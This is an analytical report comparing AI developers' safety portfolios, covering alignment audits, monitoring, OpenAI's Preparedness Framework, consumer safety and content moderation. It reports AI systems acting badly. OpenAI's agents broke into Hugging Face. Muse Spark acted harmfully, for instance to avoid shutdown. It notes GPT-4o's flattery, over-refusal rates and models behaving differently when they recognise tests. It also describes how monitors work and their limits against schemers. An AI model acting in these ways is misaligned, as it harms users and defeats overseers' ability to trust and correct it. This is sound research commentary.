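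Much of the group's other work concerns the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem. Many researchers doubted that this text was worth monitoring because it often misrepresents how a model reached its answer. The group argued that this happens mainly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text. It argued that on hard tasks the model has to write down its reasoning to succeed, so the text should contain some information useful for monitoring. The group tested this argument in experiments and developed a way to measure how far it would still hold for new kinds of model. It is also preparing for models that reason without readable text. With Google's security staff, it has built monitors into AI agents the company uses internally.

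Shah and Farquhar take some credit for persuading the industry that readable reasoning is worth preserving. They may be right, though they are judging their own team's influence.

### What each company emphasises

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both study interpretability, AI control and automated audits. Google DeepMind's auditing tool, Gram, builds on Anthropic's Petri but focuses more narrowly on sabotage. Both companies have also found that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better, while Gemini sometimes behaved worse, apparently because it treated the test as one of strategic skill.

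The clearest differences are in emphasis. Anthropic puts more into the basic science of what happens inside a model, training Claude to follow its Constitution, and automating alignment research. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, but not as its main aim. Google DeepMind puts more into debate, the mathematics of agency, and technical measures that regulators could use. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah say that most other company safety teams don't seem to do this regulatory work, though it makes up less than half of their own team's work.

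| Research | Main purpose | Use on company models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: alignment audits | Catching misalignment before release | Yes, on new Claude models |
| Anthropic: Jacobian lens | Basic science and better audits | Yes, to examine released models |
| Anthropic: automated researchers | Aligning future models | An early version of Opus 4.8 and small open models |
| Google DeepMind: probes | Blocking misuse now | Yes, in Gemini's safeguards |
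| Google DeepMind: Deep Alignment | Aligning Gemini and its successors | Works with Gemini teams to change released models |
| Google DeepMind: monitoring and control | Limiting harm from a misaligned model | Yes, in agents used inside the company |
| Google DeepMind: debate | Supervising systems that outperform people | No reported use |
| Google DeepMind: theory of agency | Inferring an agent's beliefs and goals | No reported use |

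Neither company reports what share of its researchers' time goes to each row of the table. The table does show that much of the research already involves current models. An audit only examines a model, but a probe in Gemini's safeguards can affect what users receive.

Both companies also use "long-term" in a fairly modest sense. Farquhar and Shah say the future systems they focus on are usually roughly as intelligent as humans, rather than superintelligent, and would accelerate progress through other advantages, such as speed. They admit that this focus has probably made the team late to some good opportunities with present models. They still expect much of the work on current AI not to carry over to more dangerous systems, which conflicts somewhat with the reasons for creating Deep Alignment. The team seems to be hedging between the two views.

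### From finding a fault to fixing it

A company can discover through interpretability research that its model is deceptive and still not know how to make it honest. Some of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's index raised this concern, which also applies to audits.

Anthropic replies that the bumpers strategy goes beyond detection, since staff are also supposed to find the cause of a problem and retrain the model. It can point to the partial fix for Claude 3.7 and to the automated researchers, which repaired faults as well as measuring them. The Jacobian lens also led to a new form of training, in which researchers trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its choices. The model then behaved less dishonestly on other tests, although it had not been trained on those tasks directly.

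Repeatedly retraining a model because it failed a check can make the check less reliable. Each round favours models that pass, and some may pass because they hide the fault better. Anthropic thinks that thousands of rounds might be safe with enough good and varied checks, but that even a handful could be too many with only two or three checks. Shah and colleagues warn of the same danger and suggest keeping some monitors out of training.

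Google DeepMind's main reply is that a company can prevent harm without first fixing the model. If a monitor catches an agent trying to sabotage code, the system can block the action, whatever the model's aims. This works only while the monitors can recognise sabotage. Shah and Farquhar find that an alignment evaluation is usually either important or feasible, but seldom both. Their most realistic tests put models in situations taken from actual use and give them a chance to do harm, but they doubt that even these would catch a very competent schemer.

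These replies are convincing when the problem has a clear cause and an easy fix, but less so when the fix means discarding months of training while a rival prepares to release its own model. *Putting up Bumpers* accepts that companies will decide how thoroughly to investigate a warning partly based on what their competitors are doing, and that the plan may need rules that give developers enough time, which better interpretability cannot provide.

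### How well fear explains the work

Threat models are a better explanation than commercial usefulness for why both companies fund alignment research, because neither debate nor a mathematical theory of agency is likely to win many customers. The order of events at Google DeepMind also fits this explanation. The group made practical work on monitoring a priority because it thought companies might soon need it, and it created Deep Alignment as AI became more capable. But the group wrote these accounts afterwards, and people tend to describe their past decisions as more orderly than they were.

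Threat models do much less to explain which research each company chose. Both companies expect AI to automate much of AI research, and both worry that a misaligned system might be doing that research. Anthropic responds with more work on basic interpretability and automated researchers, while Google DeepMind does more work on debate and readable reasoning. The researchers themselves probably account for part of the difference. Jan Leike, who worked on AI-assisted safety research at OpenAI, is an author of *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team chooses problems partly to suit its skills.

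Hiring also makes it hard to treat a team's fears as an independent cause of its priorities. Farquhar and Shah prefer applicants who believe that AGI may come soon and could threaten humanity's survival. A team that recruits this way will keep reporting a strong fear of misalignment, whatever the rest of Google thinks. Their team describes itself as more focused on severe harm from advanced AI than the rest of Google DeepMind, so its priorities can't be taken to represent the whole company's. Gemini Safety has a different job, and neither team publishes its budget.

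Farquhar and Shah expect their team to spend a growing share of its effort putting research into practice, and they plan to keep investing in amplified oversight. The next few years should provide a better test of whether the demands of the product or the threat matters more in how the team assigns its staff. If staff move from debate to Gemini while the team still expects to need debate, the product will have mattered more.

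## OpenAI's spread across research, thresholds and consumer safety

OpenAI fits neither side of the common claim because it does several kinds of safety work. It employs alignment researchers, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. It also has to keep a chatbot with more than a billion weekly users from harming teenagers and people in crisis, which is closer to the work of a social media company. Its Preparedness Framework is a policy that ties safeguards to tests of dangerous abilities. These kinds of work developed under different pressures, so OpenAI is a useful case for testing explanations of why companies' safety work differs.

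### A succession of safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Within a year, according to the column in Mint, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. The pledge is weak evidence of spending because outsiders could not check how much computing power the team received.

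Aaron Holmes of The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI had moved the remaining researchers into its wider research arm. Critics took the move as a sign that OpenAI wasn't serious about safety. But by the Future of Life Institute's count, OpenAI published far more research on large-scale risks in both 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Some of the 2024 papers probably began in the old team, but the 2025 papers are less likely to have started there.

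OpenAI later dissolved its AGI Readiness team too. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other divisions, according to a Platformer report relayed in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026).

A larger change followed in July. Wired reported that all the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* relayed the news, including the departure of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) supports this account by quoting a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and his statement to Wired. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing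 them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and included OpenAI's denial. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because it is about whether the new structure still counts as a Preparedness team. Under that structure, senior researchers lead separate work on cyberattack, on biology and chemistry, and on AI self-improvement, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

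TNW points out that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed", while specialists who sit with the engineers may get a faster response. But the new structure may leave nobody with the whole picture, and people trying to finish a product may find it harder to object to its release. The duties continued and apparently nobody lost a job, which is the important point for the mix of safety work.

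### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework should produce the same safeguards whoever runs the teams. Under the April 2025 version, for example, a model that speeds up OpenAI's own research reaches the High threshold if it has the same effect, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

Staff begin with automated tests, each with a cut-off chosen in advance. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, they test a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. They treat the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because somebody may later find a better way to use it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold,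 or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on safeguards. They list the ways the harm could happen, choose a safeguard for each and decide how to measure whether it works. To address malicious users, they might argue that nobody can get past the model's refusals, that monitoring would catch such users before they did much damage, or that only trusted customers have access. To address misalignment, they might argue that the model has sound values, that overseers would stop it, or that it can't reach the systems it would need. One test result can therefore create work for alignment researchers, investigators and security engineers at once.

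For High capability in self-improvement, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires only stronger security. This is odd, because OpenAI says it worries that self-improvement could cause people to lose control of the AI system, and better protection against theft does little to prevent that. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk or act without consulting the group. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep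 its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical ability, but it was still working on the revision when one did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way in August 2026, when the company already suspected that Astra had reached that level in cyberattack. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had.

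### What the 2025 revision added and dropped

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), differed from its successor in several ways.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked abilities | Cyberattack, CBRN weapons, persuasion, model autonomy | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement |
| Abilities under study | A continuing search for unknown dangers | Long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons |
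| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Check on safeguards | Repeat the ability tests on the protected model | Test each safeguard by itself |
| Safety drills | A task for the Preparedness team | Lower priority |

The new check on safeguards was an improvement. A model that refuses every question will fail a test of its knowledge of weapons, but anyone who finds a jailbreak can still get that knowledge. OpenAI itself called the old method flawed, and the otherwise critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the company's earlier approach to misuse as "deeply confused".

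Practical limits explain some of the other changes, and they don't imply that the danger had shrunk. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off the main list partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI justified its greater use of automated tests by how quickly it was improving its models.

OpenAI also introduced five criteria for tracking an ability. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A footnote credits part of this list to the framework of Meta, whose business is very different. This borrowing makes it harder to read such a list as a record of one company's own fears.

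The 2023 version put a Preparedness team in charge of research, tests, forecasts and reports. The 2025 version assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board's committee, but not to a Preparedness team. Around the same time, the team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post to become an intern in a group that works on health care. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, that the company had put all governance of this kind under the advisory group. The team's omission from the policy looks more important in hindsight, given the dispute more than a year later over whether the team still existed.

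### How persuasion left and came back

In 2023 OpenAI treated persuasion as a possible cause of catastrophe. It would rate a model high risk if the model could persuade as well as someone able to change the politics of a whole country, and critical if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company worried that AI would make such persuasion almost free, and that people could use it to control states or extract secrets.

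OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category from its safety framework in 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where a picture came from, and that persuasion did not meet its new criteria, which covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

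The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced. He accepted that society must respond to persuasion too, but did not think this excused OpenAI, and cited the company's own description of the critical level. His objection is strong because a model that could talk almost anyone into anything could presumably talk an engineer into handing over his password, so the harm could be both sudden and severe. OpenAI's reasons are more convincing for a milder case, a model that writes good propaganda, where the damage is gradual and hard to measure before release. OpenAI could have kept the extreme case on its list of abilities under study.

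OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote with new laws in mind. The framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the laws seem to have changed OpenAI's list of risks more than its practices. The company still calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but not for manipulation, and it still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

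### Safety for a mass audience

OpenAI's work on everyday harms grew largely out of failures that its users could see. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and people soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the usual tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later promised to treat such behavioural faults as grounds for stopping a launch.

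The mistake was an alignment failure as much as a trust and safety one, since the model had learned to win approval at the expense of being useful. It also complicates the idea that safety follows usefulness, because training on ratings of what people liked in the moment made the product worse.

Conversations with people in distress are a different problem, because even a tiny share of users is a lot of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported that a new version of its model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations,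 by the company's own definition of unsatisfactory.

These users are also hard to find because they are rare. Suppose a detector recognised 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among 800 million users, it would correctly flag about 1.1 million and wrongly flag about 8 million, so nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes. Showing a crisis line to everyone flagged would do little harm, but calling their families would do a great deal of harm. A developer with a small audience of business customers rarely has to make this choice.

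Protections for minors involve a similar trade-off. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The next month the company introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and receive alerts about signs of acute distress. In January 2026 it began to estimate users' ages from their behaviour and account details. It applies stricter settings to anyone who seems under 18, and adults misjudged as minors can prove their age. The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up this work.

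A large audience also gives OpenAI a reason to hold people's attention. Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist who left early in 2026, warned that the company was optimising its models for engagement over users' welfare, according to Mint. This is one former employee's judgement, but it fits Strauss and colleagues' argument that companies neglect harms from profitable use. Fewer bad answers to people in crisis would not refute her warning, because a chatbot could respond well to a suicidal user and still encourage a lonely one to talk to it all evening.

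### Watching the models at work

Much of OpenAI's current alignment effort goes into chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded this monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Before then, the company had focused on monitoring models in internal use and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored some other work that involved tools.

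In the new system, classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole course of the task, looking for data theft, destructive acts, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

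OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. If those models need 100 chips, monitoring needs about 20 more. This doesn't show how much of OpenAI's total computing goes to alignment. The 2023 Superalignment pledge gave a similar figure, but it measured something different, and the resemblance is a coincidence. The pledge was for research on a problem that had not yet arrived, while the monitoring guards against a repeat of something that had just happened.

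OpenAI also uses its models to test the boundaries of its research systems continuously with simulated attacks, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. Models can test far more than human testers could, but an attacking model may share the blind spots of the model it is supposed to help contain.

Monitoring detects bad behaviour without removing its cause, so OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It is improving the reward models that score answers in training, so that they detect unsafe conduct more often, and training its models to be more honest about what they have done. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty, human agency and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares the new text with Anthropic's constitution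 and reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect it. The Model Spec now guides both coding agents that might exceed their authority and chatbots that might flatter teenagers, which is another reason OpenAI's alignment and consumer safety work are hard to count separately.

### Threats, audience and departures

The expansion of monitoring is the best evidence that threats shape OpenAI's portfolio. The company acted after new evidence of danger and accepted research delays and a large computing bill. Commercial motives alone explain this less easily, although OpenAI also had regulators and customers to reassure after the break-in. Threats are a less complete explanation for the framework's main categories, which OpenAI changed partly according to what it could measure.

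ChatGPT's audience explains OpenAI's consumer safety work much better. Flattery by the model, suicidal users and children's accounts fall outside the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI acted on them after public complaints, a lawsuit and evidence from its own users. OpenAI faces these problems on this scale only because of what it sells and to whom, though one could also call them threats.

Departures and reorganisations explain the names of OpenAI's safety teams. Superalignment ended after its leaders left, and OpenAI did not claim that the problem the team worked on had become less serious. In September 2026 OpenAI was still warning that people could lose practical control over AI development if AI systems improved themselves without safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February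 to run Preparedness, now works on that risk.

The effect of the reorganisations on the work is harder to establish. The July merger of safety and research cannot have been a response to the attack on Hugging Face, because Wired reported the merger before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. When the company expanded its monitoring in August, the safety, security and research staff who had to respond to its alerts had already been told to work under the new structure, and may have been used to it. Counting only named teams would show that three safety programmes, and perhaps a fourth, have ended since 2024, but would miss the growth in monitoring.

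## Content safety at Meta and other developers

Whether Meta puts content integrity first, as is commonly claimed, depends on whether we count the whole company or only its AI models. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a US Senate committee that around 40,000 people at Meta worked on safety and security, and that the company had spent about $5 billion on this in the previous year. No company's alignment team is close to that size. The claim is true by this measure, but the figures include Meta's social networks, so they reveal little about Meta as an AI developer. Meta's reports on its newest models suggest very different priorities.

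### From posts to chatbot answers

Content integrity begins with written rules. Policy staff decide, for example, when a picture of a wound is news and when it glorifies violence, and they need definitions precise enough for thousands of reviewers to reach the same decision. Automated systems then look for posts that break the rules. Some compare each upload with a database of known material, such as images of child abuse, and others are classifiers. The systems remove clear cases and send doubtful ones to human reviewers, who start with the most severe and fastest-spreading posts. Users whose posts are removed can appeal, and a few hard cases reach Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that can overrule the company.

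The company also needs to know what it missed. The number of posts it removes is a poor guide, because this rises both when detection improves and when abuse becomes more common. Meta therefore estimates prevalence, which is how often people see harmful content:

prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views

If reviewers check a random sample of 10,000 views and five of them are of violating content, prevalence is 0.05%. Because prevalence measures views, one violent video with a million views raises it far more than a thousand videos that nobody opens.

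Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, describes how the company tests Meta AI, the assistant in its apps. Staff work from a list of dozens of risk categories, grouped into several tiers by severity, with stricter rules for users under 18. For each category they keep test questions, some blunt and some ambiguous, that they never use in training. They measure the violation rate, which is the share of answers that break the rules, in the languages most common on Meta's services. Language models grade the answers, and staff calibrate their grades against human labels. After release, automated monitoring checks real conversations for signs that the assistant has become less safe.

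Other parts of social media moderation don't work as well for chatbots. A post can have thousands of readers who could report it, but a chatbot's answer usually has one, who may have asked for exactly that answer, so the company gets fewer reports. Chatbots also have no close equivalent to appeals, since a user who gets an unjustified refusal can usually only rephrase the question. Developers instead measure false refusals before release. Muse Spark by itself refused 11.0% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, but Meta AI's default mode, which adds further safeguards, refused 30.3%. However, a company can retrain a chatbot that keeps breaking the rules, which it can't do with social media users.

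Meta reports that its assistant met the company's standards in every content category, but gives no violation rates. It also set those standards partly by looking at competing assistants, so a product might pass by being no worse than its rivals.

### Meta in the Llama years

From 2023 to 2025 Meta's main language models were the Llama series, whose weights anyone could download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can investigate suspicious accounts and quickly add a filter, but it can't do either for a copy on someone else's computer, and whoever has that copy can train it to stop refusing requests. Much of Meta's safety work therefore had to happen before release, through refusal training and red teaming, or take the form of safeguard models that other developers could install.

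Meta did some work on severe risks in this period. It published CyberSecEval, which tests whether models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks, and METR lists it among the organisations that had assessed whether AI could help with biological weapons. But its first frontier safety framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's list of research on large-scale risks includes only six Meta publications from these three years.

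The common claim about Meta's mix of safety work fits the Llama years best, though Meta was not especially strict about content. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme and said it would aim automated detection mainly at severe violations, relying on user reports for lesser ones. That August, Reuters reported that Meta's internal chatbot rules had allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. These episodes don't refute the claim, because a company can spend most of its safety budget on content and still choose lenient rules. But they make it harder to attribute the mix to a special concern for everyday harms.

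### What Meta tests in its Muse models

In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark, after what Fortune (2026) describes as a nine-month rebuilding of its AI technology. The main text of the Muse Spark safety report is 140 pages long, with 56 pages on severe risks, 44 on the model's general behaviour, including honesty and flattery, and three on content safety. Page counts are a crude measure, especially because Meta left out its content safety results. But the report also names about 120 contributors, 16 of them core contributors, and Meta lists none of those 16 under content safety.

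After testing Muse Spark without safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The company therefore rated it high risk and added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of users' behaviour, which is possible because Meta runs the model itself. With the safeguards in place, the system refused 98.0% of requests in one biology test, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. The comparison favours Meta because it tested its own finished product against rival models without the extra protections in their apps.

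On loss of control, Meta's framework focuses on the company's ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it at work, rather than trying to list every possible disaster. Many of those disasters could happen only if these controls failed. Staff therefore test whether a model can pursue a hidden goal alongside its assigned task, whether it deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and whether it could speed up AI research so much that evaluation falls behind.

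Muse Spark was poor at pursuing hidden goals, and Meta rated the risk moderate or lower. However, in a test of whether an AI agent would do harm, for instance to avoid being shut down, Muse Spark acted harmfully in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 never did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. In a follow-up, Meta found that this recognition affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which had influenced the decision to release the model.

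By July, when Meta released an updated version, the rate of harmful actions had fallen to 1.1%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). This suggests that Meta was training its models to be safer as well as reporting on them. However, the new model's score on a test of situational awareness, or understanding of its own circumstances, had risen from 29.3 to 55.1, so some of the improvement could have come from the model getting better at noticing when it was being tested.

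The July model was also much better at cyberattacks. It solved 92.9% of the challenges in Cybench, a hacking test, up from 65.4%, and Meta could no longer rule out high risk in that domain either. Meta added refusals and monitoring for cyber misuse and opened the model to outside developers. The July report has no separate chapter on content safety, but Meta's content policy still defines violations in its general jailbreak tests, so the people who write content rules help decide what the misuse safeguards should block. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a version that reasons for longer, covers the same three severe risks.

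Some of Meta's everyday safety work has little to do with moderating posts. In October 2026 the company released Muse Wonder, built to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that the model card again covers chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) puts privacy first among the company's safety measures, because an agent that reads messages and calendars could reveal their contents to the wrong person. Muse Spark had done badly on privacy. In one test, which used a deliberately strict measure, it disclosed 78.3% of the details about a user in at least one inappropriate context. A month before Muse Wonder's launch, Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) explained to users how far they could trust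 the company's Muse agent.

The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's index credited Meta's framework with "more details of risk identification and threat modeling" and noted that Meta's bug bounties now cover catastrophic risks, but it still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit the company. A detailed framework shows only what Meta intends to do, so the test results in its model reports are better evidence of a change. Most of this evidence concerns evaluation and safeguards and reveals much less about whether Meta has a large programme of basic alignment research.

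### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral

The developers grouped as "others" in the common claim differ widely. The table compares what four of them publish on each of the five kinds of safety work, according to METR, the Future of Life Institute and the companies' own frameworks. "Nothing found" means that these sources describe no such work, though the company may do it privately or publish it elsewhere.

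| | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | Framework covers loss of control | Nothing found | Tests for deception and flattery, but no qualifying research | Nothing found |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Weapons, cyberattack, autonomy | Weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research | Weapons and cyberattack, but no results on automated AI research | Nothing found |
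| Misuse safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing found |
| Trust and safety | Nothing found | Nothing found | Failing grade for current harms | Weak results on safety benchmarks |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing found |

Microsoft and Amazon have gaps under trust and safety because the sources don't cover this work for them. Frontier frameworks deal with severe risks, and the index doesn't grade either company. Both companies do some of this work, since they sell content filters to their cloud customers. In METR's comparison, Microsoft gave conditions for halting a model's development as well as its release, while Amazon and xAI gave conditions only for halting release.

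xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmarks. This should make its policy easier to enforce, but the Future of Life Institute's panel found no procedure that connects a bad result to a decision about release. It also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Mistral, a French developer, promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, as did the other signatories, but the institute had found none by June 2026. Its leaders tend to play down severe risks. Many of its models are free to download, which makes guarding their weights pointless.

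As far as outsiders can tell, xAI and Mistral do comparatively little work on either alignment or content, so neither is a good example of a company that neglects alignment in order to work on content. A weak alignment programme does not imply a strong content programme, and the common claim is probably appealing partly because people assume that it does.

### Where content rules are compulsory

Chinese developers fit the description better, because Chinese law requires content safety. Rules that took effect in August 2023 forbid public AI services to generate content such as material that incites people to overthrow the state or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. They also require output to reflect "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

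A 2024 technical standard turns these duties into routine work by requiring developers to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords to block and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. A developer's model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The methods resemble Meta's, but the purposes differ. The same filter may protect a child from sexual material and prevent an adult from reading about a political protest, so a count of content safety staff in China would include both protection and censorship work.

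The effect may be visible in the Future of Life Institute's index. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Z.ai both got their best scores in the current harms category, where they scored higher than Meta. DeepSeek did worse. None of the three had published a full safety framework, and the index's panel thought their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. The panel called it "complete passivity" to leave the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance.

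This judgement is fair for what the companies publish, but the companies differ. The same panel found that Alibaba disclosed more about its models' misaligned tendencies than its peers, and that it divides safety work between the Qwen team and a company-wide security team. Z.ai builds some safety research into its products and takes measures against threats from models in internal use. Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey, so the evidence on the other two is thinner.

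Comparisons of company frameworks also miss frontier-risk work elsewhere in China. The 2024 standard advises developers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including all three discussed here, signed safety commitments through an industry association. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework for frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI, and tested leading models for dangerous abilities. In the United States, much of this work happens inside the companies. If public institutes do more of it in China, an index that grades companies will understate China's work on frontier risks, though the companies themselves may still do little.

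### Belief or inheritance

A developer might favour content safety because its leaders think present harms matter most. Zuckerberg came close to this view when he told the Financial Times that AI "can be engineered with normal guardrails" and rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. If AI is an ordinary technology, ordinary methods such as rules, filters and monitoring should be enough.

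Alternatively, the mix may come from Meta's history of running social networks. The company already had the staff and methods for content safety, and it put its chatbot in apps that teenagers already used. The law also requires some of this work. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, obliges very large platforms to assess the risks they create and to handle complaints about moderation. These obligations would apply even if a company's leaders were very worried about misalignment.

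The evidence suggests that Meta's focus on content safety was inherited from its social media business more than it was chosen out of concern for present harms. Meta loosened its moderation in 2025 and approved the chatbot rules that Reuters uncovered, which a company that cared most about present harms would be unlikely to do. The Chinese developers show that a legal duty can create a content programme whatever a company's leaders believe. Meta says it treats suicide and self-harm strictly because its assistant operates in messaging and social apps, where it may encounter people in distress.

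Zuckerberg's trust in normal guardrails may better explain what Meta does about severe risks. Someone with that belief would want to test models thoroughly and block dangerous requests, but would see less need for basic research into how to align a system more capable than its supervisors. The Muse reports roughly fit this pattern. However, the law could produce the same pattern, since it is easier to require a company to publish tests than to make it do original research.

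### The harms with a record

There is a serious case for a content-heavy mix, whatever its cause. Everyday harms have identifiable victims. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, which allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. A developer can study such cases, change its product and see whether fewer of them occur. The evidence on severe risks is much less direct. Meta called Muse Spark high risk because it could not rule out that the model would help with a weapon, a conclusion a company can reach without anyone having built one. It seems reasonable for a developer with a limited budget to start with problems that are known to be real and on which it can measure progress.

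The usual reply is that the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose AI has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, yet there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an accident. A company that waited for documented cases would probably do nothing for a decade. But nobody knows whether the true figure is 1% or a thousandth of that, and people can justify almost any budget by imagining a large enough disaster. Severe risks are no longer purely hypothetical, though, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

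Not all everyday harms are well documented. Claims in lawsuits are allegations, and it is hard to establish what a suicidal person would have done without the chatbot. Addiction and deskilling are even harder to measure. The best-documented harms tend to be those that content integrity teams have spent years learning to count, such as threats or instructions for self-harm, so the record partly reflects what these teams know how to measure.

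## Why misuse safeguards concentrate on biological weapons

Companies built their strongest misuse safeguards for biological weapons first, although publicly documented AI misuse consists mostly of other crimes, such as hacking and fraud. Fear of rare disasters could explain this choice. But companies can also test models on biology fairly easily, governments care about the subject, and most customers never ask about it.

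### Biology came first

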